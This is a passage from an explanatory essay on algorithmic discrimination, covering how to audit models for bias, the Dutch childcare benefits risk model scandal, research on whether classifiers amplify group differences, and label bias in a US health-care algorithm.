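Comparing the algorithm only with existing judges leaves out other options that may be better than either. Yale Scientific describes a New York law, in force from January 2020, that let people arrested for non-violent crimes go free before trial without bail, whatever their predicted risk. The Center for Court Innovation projected that the law could cut the number of pretrial detainees by 43%, almost the same as the 41.9% in the bail simulation. The figures aren't equivalent, because the simulation held crime constant and the projection did not.

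### Finding and fixing an algorithm's bias

Proving that a person discriminated is difficult because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. By one estimate that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite, hiring managers spend an average of six seconds on each résumé. An algorithm's developers, by contrast, have to specify what it should predict, which features it may use and which records it will learn from. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that any discrimination by the finished model comes from these choices or from the way the developers trained it. An investigator with access to the data and the model could run several tests:

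- Change one detail about an applicant and see whether the answer changes. Joe Collier's test at St George's was a version of this.
- Train the model to predict a different outcome and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. If a firm says it chose attendance because that is what it values most, years of its own performance reviews may show otherwise.
- Train it on invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting model still strongly prefers white applicants, somebody has probably tampered with the procedure.
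- Train a rival model on the firm's data. If the rival is much more accurate, the firm may have weakened its own model on purpose.

The last test would miss some of the problems described in earlier sections. When a model exaggerates a group difference because that gives the most accurate yes-or-no answers, a rival model trained for accuracy will do the same. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare the gap in the decisions with the gap in the records.

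Once someone finds a bias, it may be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. An algorithm without data on sex underestimates women's future sales, for the same reason that a race-blind model overstated Black defendants' risk in Mayson's example. If the algorithm has that information and enough data, it can learn to give the ratings no weight for women. This works only because sales are an independent check on the managers.

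An institution can also use an algorithm to estimate the trade-offs of a change. A university could rank applicants by predicted grades, then calculate how far the average predicted grade would fall, if at all, for each increase in the number of minority students it admits. The university would still have to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

Investigators often can't get the access they need to examine an algorithm. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and its owner hasn't revealed how it combines them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that vendors want to protect their products, and that some firms don't keep the data needed to reconstruct a decision. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without new rules, so they want the law to require institutions to store the training data and models and make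 them available for examination.

ProPublica could measure the errors of COMPAS even though the model was secret, because it needed only the scores and the later records. But those can't show why two people got different scores, or which change to the model would help. Having access to a program also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. St George's had its own program on site, but used it for all the initial selection for about four years before Collier tested it.

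## The view that institutions use the score to justify what they already do

Some critics think most of the harm comes from institutions using scores to defend their existing practices. An institution's practice produces records, a model turns the records into a score, and officials cite the score as a neutral reason for the practice. They can cite it when somebody complains, even if the institution has never examined the program. They could do so whether the model had copied prejudice, exaggerated it or accurately predicted an unequal world, so this argument is compatible with any of the other three views about where the scores come from.

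### The premises

The argument needs six premises:

1. The institution's past practice disadvantaged a group, and its records contain the results.
2. A model trained on those records gives the group worse scores.
3. Officials, courts or the public regard the score as more neutral than the decisions it learned from.
4. As a result, fewer people challenge the practice, or their challenges fail more often.
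5. The score is not independent evidence that the practice is right.
6. An institution should not defend a practice with evidence that the practice itself produced.

The first four claims are empirical, and the sixth is moral. An investigator can check the first two against the records and the model. The third and fourth concern how people react, so testing them requires comparing decisions made with a score to similar decisions made without one.

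The fifth is mostly a matter of logic. Write x for what the institution knows about an applicant, R for its past records, S for the score and M for whether the applicant really qualifies. The model calculates S from x and R alone, so

P(M | x, R, S) = P(M | x, R)

Someone who knew x and R, and could work out everything they imply, would learn nothing more from the score S. A caseworker can't do that with 100,000 files, so the score may still be a useful summary. But suppose a caseworker distrusts a parent because the office has always distrusted parents like her, and the model gives her a high risk score because it learned from the office's files. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since both judgments have the same origin. A careful check of randomly chosen files would be much better evidence.

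### What the main writers claim

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict rules of calculation more because outsiders distrust them than because the rules give better answers. The US Army Corps of Engineers standardised its cost-benefit analysis after railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans for dams. French state engineers, who had more prestige and security, could rely more on their own judgment. Porter wrote that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." His argument isn't about discrimination, and he recognised that rules also restrict the officials who adopt them.

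In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble describes searching Google for "black girls" in 2011 and getting pornography on the first page. She argues that people trust search results much as they would trust a library, although advertising and Google's commercial interests help determine what they see. Google wasn't defending a decision about any particular person, so her case supports the third premise more than the fourth.

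Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) makes the broadest claim. Her term "the New Jim Code" covers technologies that reproduce existing inequality but are promoted and seen as more objective or progressive than older forms of discrimination. She includes technologies whose makers meant well. One of her examples is a 2016 beauty contest with automated judges. The organisers presented it as impartial, but only one of its 44 winners had dark skin.

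Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), studied public services for poor Americans. Indiana began automating much of its welfare system in 2006 and denied a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. The system often treated a missing document as a failure to cooperate. Eubanks thinks such tools let a society ration help without facing the people it refuses. Tools can do this without a score learned from data, and much of the harm in Indiana came from rigid rules and lost paperwork.

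In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that data never settles which general pattern a model should infer, so developers have to rely on values in designing the model as well as in the choice of data and the final decision. For example, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If she is right, even a model trained on perfect records would not be neutral, which undermines an institution's defence that its score is neutral. But her argument doesn't show that people believe this defence, and a value-laden choice need not disadvantage anyone unfairly.

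### The Dutch risk model

Critics of government algorithms cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal more often than any other case. The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for working and studying parents, from a third for those with high incomes to 96% for those with low ones. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the correct amount later, so parents sometimes have to pay money back.

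In 2013 the office introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications that might contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, relying largely on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. Developers compared past applications that had turned out correct with ones the office had classed as incorrect. The model then gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, and part of it could adjust itself as new cases came in. The office automatically approved applications with low scores. Civil servants reviewed those with the highest scores, but the system didn't show why a score was high.

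One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that separating Dutch citizens from everyone else is a distinction by nationality, which seems right. A news feature in the AI Incident Database instead names dual nationality as a major risk indicator, along with low income. Somebody with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would count as Dutch under Amnesty's account but as a dual national under the news feature's.

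The model was trained to predict whether the office had found an application incorrect. If officials had checked foreigners' applications more strictly, they would have found more mistakes in them, and the model would have learned to rate foreigners as a higher risk. People who read Dutch as a second language might also make more mistakes on the forms. Checking a random sample of applications equally strictly would help separate these explanations.

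### What officials did with the scores

A high score led the office to suspend payments immediately. It then asked parents to prove they were entitled to the money, but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. The civil servant reviewing the case could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. The office could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits if a signature was missing or the parent had paid their own share of the costs late.

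Parents with that label who owed more than €3,000 were also automatically recorded as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so they could not repay in instalments. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. Amnesty reports evictions, bankruptcies and divorces. It also says the office had a perverse incentive, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

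Officials also used nationality without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, so the alert concerned about 2% of those investigated. Some civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The first complaints about profiling came from people who worked with the parents. According to DutchNews (2019), a daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven also reported its concerns. The tax office denied the allegation about nationality.

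In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the office had discriminated. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. According to Enforcement Tracker's summary, the authority concluded that the office had not needed the nationality data to assess applications, combat organised fraud or run the risk system, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that an algorithm had handled personal data illegally and that this had led to discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

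In 2022, the authority imposed a larger fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). People often confuse the two cases. The list included some of the parents but went well beyond childcare benefits (DutchNews, 2022). The tax office's own research found that it had told staff to judge the risk of fraud partly by nationality and appearance (Techzine, *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*).

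### What the model caused and what law and policy caused

The office used the model to help choose whom to investigate, while law and policy determined what happened to them. Because the rules were harsh, a parent who had forgotten a signature could have lost a year's benefits even without the model. If the rules had been milder, a high score might have led to little more than a letter asking for the signature.

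| Harm | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Non-Dutch applicants faced more investigations | The citizenship factor in the model, and officials' own searches by nationality |
| Payments stopped before anyone had found a mistake | The policy of suspending benefits after a high score |
| Parents had to repay everything because of a small mistake | The tax office's strict reading of the law |
| Parents could not repay in instalments | The automatic €3,000 rule |
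| Poor families owed the most | The benefit formula, which had paid them more |

The causes also multiplied one another's effects. Suppose that 10% of applications contain a mistake and officials review 1,000 applications. If they choose at random, they find about 100 mistakes. With a model that triples their success rate, they find about 300, and under an all-or-nothing rule three times as many families lose everything. A more accurate model could therefore have done more harm, even if it had no information about nationality.

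The model played no part in the cases of some of the best-known victims. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families, whose benefits it had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, and its rulings gave the practice more authority than a risk score could have. Amnesty itself presents the model as a small but underreported part of the scandal.

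### The number of families and the state of compensation

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 the authorities had recognised 43,753 victims, according to official answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). A quick initial check had missed 14,805 of them. The average award after a full assessment was about €40,400, though roughly 60% of victims received the minimum. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion.

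The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If so, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The ministry did not explicitly contradict the findings at first but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). In July the responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the office's mailing records show that it sent parents a standard letter, but not whether or how the parents replied. She won't reopen the assessments, and parents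 can keep their compensation.

Neither figure measures the harm done by the model. The July letter lists five signs that the office was biased against an individual parent, such as stopping the benefit without looking at the case or refusing it over the slightest irregularity. Neither a high risk score nor nationality is on the list. Amnesty had already objected in 2021 that the compensation scheme offered no effective redress for discrimination by the model.

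Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as income or a home. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in total. It aims to compensate everyone financially by the end of 2027. But the foundation that handles most of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September and needs to settle at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the roughly 7,250 requests it had in July would take two years. The final cost may also rise, because a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. The ruling was published on 25 November, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised it with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

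### Does a model make discrimination easier to defend?

Institutions justified discrimination long before they had models. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and officials could present the tests as a neutral requirement while deciding who passed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a model at least leaves something for investigators to examine. The Dutch case partly supports them. The tax office could deny that its staff cared about nationality, but it was much harder to deny that the model used citizenship as a factor.

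The case also doesn't fit the legitimation argument neatly. The office kept the model's workings secret, so it could hardly have used them to persuade parents that its decisions were fair. If the score lent authority to those decisions, it probably did so inside the office, where civil servants received files marked as high risk with no explanation. That could have made them more suspicious of the parents, but to show that it did, researchers would have to compare the civil servants' decisions on similar files with and without a high score.

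Defenders of the argument can reply that it only requires models to make discrimination easier to justify, not to be the only or best way of justifying it. They can also say that written evidence is little help to people who can't see it. The model had been in use for about seven years when the data protection authority published its findings, and the complaints that prompted the investigation came from people who had noticed which parents were losing money. Officials' own practices also left written evidence, such as the search for Ghanaian applicants and the instructions about appearance.

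Like Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, Amnesty wants more disclosure, and it calls for a public register of government algorithms and a compulsory human rights assessment. They differ more over which data a model may use, since Amnesty wants to ban nationality, ethnicity and their proxies from risk scores for law enforcement. But as the example of the biased sales managers showed, a model sometimes needs data on a person's group to correct for prejudice in the records. In the Dutch case, this correction would have required an independent check on which applications were actually wrong, because otherwise the model could only learn from the office's own decisions.

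## Evidence on whether training enlarges the bias in the data

Researchers can test the first disagreement between these views by measuring whether a model's predictions differ between groups by more than the labels do. Most of these tests use photographs, and the results depend heavily on how researchers measure the difference.

### Men, women and cooking

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, published the first measurement of whether training enlarges bias. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people or things involved, including the agent, who performs the activity. After dropping activities that don't centre on people, they had about 60,000 photographs of 212 activities. Men were the agent in 33% of the cooking photographs in the training data, but in 16% of the model's cooking predictions for new photographs.

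Their score starts from each group's share of an activity:

b(activity, group) = c(activity, group) / (c(activity, men) + c(activity, women))

Here c is the number of times the activity and the group occur together. Amplification is calculated for the sex that accounts for more than half of an activity in the training data, and equals that sex's share in the predictions minus its share in the training data. For cooking, this is 84% − 67%, or 0.17. The average was 0.050 over all the activities, and 0.036 over 66 kinds of object in COCO, another set of photographs.

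Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average came from large increases in a minority of them. Between the data and the predictions, men's share of the people serving something fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. The model was also weak, getting the activity and the role right only about 24% of the time. The earlier theory of the most accurate guess predicts the most exaggeration when a model is weak, so a better model might have exaggerated less.

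Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the problem without retraining. Their method uses the predictions for all the test photographs together. If men's share of the predicted cooks is more than 5 percentage points from their share in the training data, the method adjusts the scores for "man cooking" and "woman cooking", chooses the best answer for every photograph again, and repeats this up to 100 times. The predictions that change are mostly close calls. On test photographs, the method reduced average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, still far below their 33% share in the training data.

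### What the score confuses

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the COCO predictions and found three faults in the score. One is that it counts only the group with the larger share of an object, so it can miss changes that affect other groups. Another is that it ignores how common each group is overall. Men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, so the score treats ovens as associated with men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so a photograph of a woman is more likely to include an oven than one of a man. The model strengthened this link between women and ovens by predicting fewer men with ovens, but the score recorded a reduction in bias.

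The third fault matters most for institutions. The model predicts both the object and the person's sex, and the score doesn't show which prediction was wrong. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% to 83% because the model was too likely to label a person a man when the photograph contained a keyboard. Predicting too many keyboards for men could also have raised the share, but the model predicted too few. It predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the photographs of men, when the true figure was 0.32%.

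Wang and Russakovsky's own measure separates the two directions. It averages s × Δ over every pair of a group and a task, where a task is something to predict, such as a keyboard:

- s is +1 if the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, and −1 otherwise.
- From group to task, Δ = P(task predicted | group) − P(task | group).
- From task to group, Δ = P(group predicted | task) − P(group | task).

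In the earlier example of two groups with interview rates of 75% and 25%, a model that predicted 89% and 11% would have a group-to-task score of 0.14. With two groups and one outcome, the score is half the change in the gap between the groups, which would grow by 28 points here.

To check that it worked, they trained new models on COCO and hid the people in the photographs. This should weaken any influence of a person's sex on the predicted object and force the models to predict the person's sex from the objects. The table gives averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals.

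| Photographs | Zhao and colleagues' score | Group to task | Task to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 |
| Person obscured by noise | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 |
| Person fully hidden | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

The scores for the two directions diverged as expected, while the older score only rose. In the original photographs, amplification from group to task was too small to distinguish from zero. Banks and courts predict in this direction, because they want to know whether a person will repay or reoffend and do not need to guess the person's sex from the answer. The best-known evidence for amplification is therefore weaker evidence about institutions than it first appears.

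Much of the original COCO result also came from miscalibration. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky changed the threshold until the two figures matched, and amplification on the older score fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger drop than Zhao and colleagues' correction had achieved. However, an average near zero can still include increases for some objects and decreases for others.

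### Hall and colleagues' controlled experiment

Photographs of people contain too many overlapping clues to show why amplification happens. Hall and colleagues therefore created groups unrelated to the content of the pictures. They took standard sets of small images of things such as clothes, animals and vehicles, and randomly divided the categories into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted some of the images, making inverted images one group and normal images the other.

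The researchers set the bias with a number ε between 0 and 0.5, inverting a share 0.5 − ε of the positive images and 0.5 + ε of the negative ones. With ε = 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. An inverted image was therefore probably negative, although inverting it did not change what it showed. Networks could detect inversion with 100% accuracy on the clothes and 96% on the harder images.

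Amplification, measured from group to task, was absent when ε was 0 because the data had no bias to amplify. It appeared at intermediate levels of bias and generally grew as the bias increased, until the bias was close to its maximum. At the maximum, the group already determined the class, so the model could not amplify the bias.

Amplification was high in small networks, fell as they became deeper or wider, and rose again in the largest ones. It also fell and then rose as the penalty on large weights increased. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks rely on inversion because they can't learn much else, while large ones learn the content of the picture and then also use inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as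 large as the one that gave the best accuracy.

More training data always improved accuracy, but amplification rose at first and then fell as the training set approached its full size. Networks trained on very little data amplified the bias less, perhaps because they memorised accidental details and never learned the group difference properly.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the group pattern but did badly on the exceptions. It declined as the networks learned the content of the images, then rose slightly near the end.

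To test whether this happened because inversion was easy to recognise, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network predicted whether an image was inverted and the content of the picture determined the group. Early in training, the predictions differed between groups by less than the labels did. The researchers then blended two pictures into each image, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. When the group picture was faint, the networks reduced the bias. Once the group picture became more visible than the class picture, amplification grew steadily.

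This is the best evidence about when a classifier exaggerates a group difference, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and trained at least 20 networks for most settings. They tested only two classes, two groups and small images. Still, many institutional predictions probably resemble the case in which amplification occurred. For example, a surname or postcode can reveal a lot about a loan applicant's group, while it is hard to tell from the application form whether they will repay.

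### Scoring English-language learners

*BRIDGE the Gap* studied test marking, a task that institutions automate. Its data came from five questions on California's science test for eighth-grade students. Each question had about 200,000 short written answers that people had marked 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got the top mark. The researchers trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, to predict the marks.

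The researchers kept only 1% of the training answers, about 1,400 per question, to imitate a test with little data. For all five questions, the gap between the groups in the share of top marks was wider in the predictions than in the human marking. The increase ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points and averaged 1.19, making the gap 3.4–9.0% wider than in the human marking. The increases were statistically significant over ten training runs for each question.

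The paper breaks amplification down into errors. Let FP be the share of a group that wrongly gets a top mark, and FN the share that wrongly misses one:

amplification = (FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others)

If the model wrongly gives top marks to 4% of other students and 2% of English learners, and wrongly denies them to 3% of each group, the gap widens by 2 points. The gap widens because other students receive more undeserved top marks, while both groups are wrongly denied them at the same rate. Errors in both directions can also cancel out, as in the earlier example of a joint model, so that the measure shows no amplification.

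Adding 20 artificial top-scoring answers to each training set reduced average amplification from 1.19 to 0.67 points without a noticeable loss of accuracy. A language model produced these answers by rewriting other students' best answers in the style of English learners. Adding 20 real answers reduced the average to 0.90, and duplicating existing answers barely helped. For one question, though, the artificial answers slightly increased amplification.

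An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found no such effect. It compared the groups' average marks on 21 questions from the same test. When the training data had the natural mix of students, the gap in the model's marks did not differ significantly from the gap in the human marks. For the six largest questions, the median gap was 0.539 marks in the human marking and 0.543 in the model's.

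Part of this null result is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues compared the gaps question by question with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and one set contained only five questions. With five questions, the test's lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 level even if the model had widened every gap. The result for the largest questions is more informative, because their models were trained on about 30,000 answers and the change was tiny. The two studies are compatible if scarce data causes a small amplification that mostly disappears with more data. But Guo and colleagues also found no widening for the questions with the least data, so this explanation is not certain.

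### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers have also reached opposite conclusions about COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. Wang and Russakovsky measured amplification from group to task and found it close to zero at almost every threshold, even though false positive rates differed greatly by race. They cited this result as a warning that a model can closely match biased records and still be unfair.

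However, "close to zero" may understate the difference. In ProPublica's counts, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had scores of 5 or more, a gap of 24 points, while 51% and 39% were recorded as reoffending, a gap of 12 points. On the measure used for the English learners, this is an amplification of 12 points, ten times the average in that study. Wang and Russakovsky's measure would give half of that, 0.06, which looks small on a graph beside a 21-point gap in false positive rates. The result fits the earlier argument that a threshold can exaggerate a difference even when the scores are calibrated. It doesn't show that training caused the exaggeration, because the cutoff of 5 was chosen after training.

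Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that models enlarge the racial bias in the COMPAS data. They compared Black defendants with others who had similar recorded characteristics, and estimated that being Black raised a person's risk score by 12–19%. They then found that logistic regression made this bias worse. Their result doesn't directly contradict Wang and Russakovsky's, because they started from the effect of race on the risk score, while Wang and Russakovsky started from recorded reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call their estimates causal, but matching people on recorded characteristics can't account for unrecorded differences.

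### Different measures give different answers

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, showed how much the choice of measure matters. They trained nine image networks on part of imSitu and scored the same predictions in five ways:

| Measure | Networks that amplified bias | Networks that reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' score | 7 | 2 |
| Wang and Russakovsky's, group to task | 0 | 9 |
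| A later version for combinations of attributes | 9 | 0 |
| Leakage, based on how well the predicted activity reveals a person's sex | 9 | 0 |
| DPA, the new measure | 4 | 5 |

The version for combinations of attributes can't detect reductions in bias, so its nine positive results are weak evidence that training enlarges it. DPA trains a separate program to guess the activity from the person's sex, once using the true activity labels and once using the network's predictions. If the program's accuracy is D in the first case and M in the second, the score is (M − D) / (M + D). Before comparing the two accuracies, Tokas and colleagues add random errors to the true labels so that the network's ordinary mistakes don't count as bias.

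They argue that DPA is the most reliable measure because it ranked the networks in almost the same order as a separate test of how strongly each one used a person's sex. This is decent evidence that DPA can identify the more biased of two networks. It doesn't show that DPA equals zero when a network neither amplifies nor reduces bias, which we need to know to say whether a network amplifies bias at all.

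DPA has an advantage when a dataset contains equal numbers of men and women for every activity. The two older measures always give zero in that case, although a network can still learn from unlabelled clues, such as hairnets worn mostly by the women who are cooking. But DPA treats unequal numbers of men and women as bias. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the data count as biased under DPA, even though a quarter of each group succeeded. For hiring, Tokas and colleagues themselves recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure.

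Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) also show, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, that scores comparing predictions on new data with the training labels pick up any difference between the two sets of data. In a test with coloured digits, such a score was 14.5 for an ordinary network and 26.7 for one they had corrected, which made the ordinary network look less biased. Their replacement score, which uses only the test data, was 1.07 for the ordinary network and 0.32 for the corrected one. But it ignores the sign of each difference, so it can't distinguish a model that exaggerates a group difference from one that shrinks it.

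Other papers use "amplification" in still different senses. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) counts a finding as amplification when the model's difference between groups runs in the opposite direction to the one in its training text, so a model that doubled an existing difference would not count. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the term means a wider gap between younger and older patients in how well a model outlines structures in their scans. Training on biased labels widened this gap even though the age groups were the same size. A count of papers that report "amplification" would therefore combine different effects.

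### What would settle how common amplification is

The experiments show that classifiers can exaggerate a group difference, but researchers chose most of the tasks because they expected to find bias. To learn how often classifiers exaggerate differences in practice, they would need a random sample of the ones institutions use. A public register of government algorithms, like the one Amnesty wants, would give them a list to sample from.

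For each classifier, researchers should compare the gap between groups in its yes-or-no decisions with the gap in the recorded outcomes of the same people, using cases it was not trained on. They should also record the gap in its average scores, to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of training. If the gap in scores matches the gap in the records and only the decisions exaggerate it, the institution could change the threshold instead of retraining the classifier.

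The samples would have to be large. If a classifier disagrees with the record for 10% of people, an auditor needs about 5,300 people from each group to measure the change in the gap to within 1.2 points, the average increase for the English learners. The developer should also retrain the model several times where possible, because Wang and Russakovsky found that networks with nearly the same accuracy could differ considerably in amplification from one run to the next. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported no margin of error.

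Missing outcomes would be harder to deal with. If a model predicts an institution's own past decisions, as a model trained on the St George's files would, every applicant has a label. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't calculate the true gap among all applicants. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, at the cost of some bad loans, and use their repayments to estimate the missing outcomes.

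## Evidence on whether the recorded group difference is real

A bank can learn who repays by lending to a few random applicants, but many institutions couldn't observe the outcome they care about even if they selected people at random. Hospitals have no record of how much care each patient needs, and courts have no record of every crime a defendant commits, so they use a substitute as the label, such as spending or arrests. If the substitute is further from the truth for one group than for another, the data has label bias. A model can then predict the label perfectly and still be systematically wrong about patients' needs or defendants' crimes.

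### Health costs and health needs

The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th could qualify with their doctor's input.

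Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. But the algorithm predicted future costs, not illness, and it predicted them well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was calibrated for cost within each group.

Equal spending on 26% more illnesses means about 21% less spending per illness. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) attributes this partly to poor insurance and unreliable transport to hospital, and partly to doctors recommending less care for Black patients. The cost records weren't false, because the health systems really had spent less per illness. The mistake was to treat spending as a measure of need, which cleaning the records couldn't have fixed.

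NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how the researchers estimated the effect of a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also recommend patients with lower scores, so the effect on actual enrolment may have been smaller. But an illness normally enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients saw doctors less often, the count of illnesses understates how sick they were.

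The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. They measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had at the same score. According to Chicago Booth, the new label reduced this bias by 86%, which is strong evidence that most of the disparity came from the choice of label.

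### Why ordinary checks miss it

An engineer who tested the original algorithm on held-back records would have found that it predicted costs accurately for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed even a conventional check of whether cost was a valid measure. Obermeyer and colleagues say no automated check can detect that an algorithm has the wrong target, because somebody first has to state what it should ideally predict. In their work with health-care organisations, they found this problem far more common than algorithms that had the right target but too little data on some group. Those organisations weren't a random sample, so the problem may be less dominant elsewhere.

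Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias formally. Write Y\* for the thing an institution wants to know, Ỹ for the recorded label and G for the group. There is label bias if

P(Y\* = Ỹ | G = g) ≠ P(Y\* = Ỹ | G ≠ g)

This definition requires the label to be right more often for one group than for the other. It misses some cases because it ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose selectors wrongly reject 10 of 100 women and wrongly accept 10 of 100 men. The label is wrong for 10% of each group, but every error favours men.

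Li and colleagues tested methods that choose which new examples to label. When the labels were biased, collecting more labels could make the model more biased, and an auditor who compared error rates could be wrong about which group was at a disadvantage.

Even random label errors can distort a comparison between groups. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, flipped labels at random and found that this changed calibration error more for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset, whether they flipped the training labels or only the test labels. An auditor who finds poor calibration in a small group should therefore check the test labels before blaming the model.

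### An experiment with prejudiced labels

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested "bias in, bias out" by changing only the prejudice in the labels. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these as the true scores, then raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same average amount.

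They trained models on the altered scores, using embeddings (lists of numbers) of the applicants' essays, letters, résumés and transcripts. The models had no field for gender. To measure bias, the researchers used language models to rewrite each application with male and female names, pronouns and other cues, and compared the two predictions. They proved that the prejudice should increase this difference by

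2b × (average change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man)

The average change was 0.91. With b = 1, the altered labels contain an extra 2-point gap between men and women, and a model should learn 1.82 points of it. The experiment broadly matched the formula. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants. Most of the original scores lay between 10 and 17, so this is an extreme amount of prejudice, but the share of women had already fallen steeply at lower values of b.

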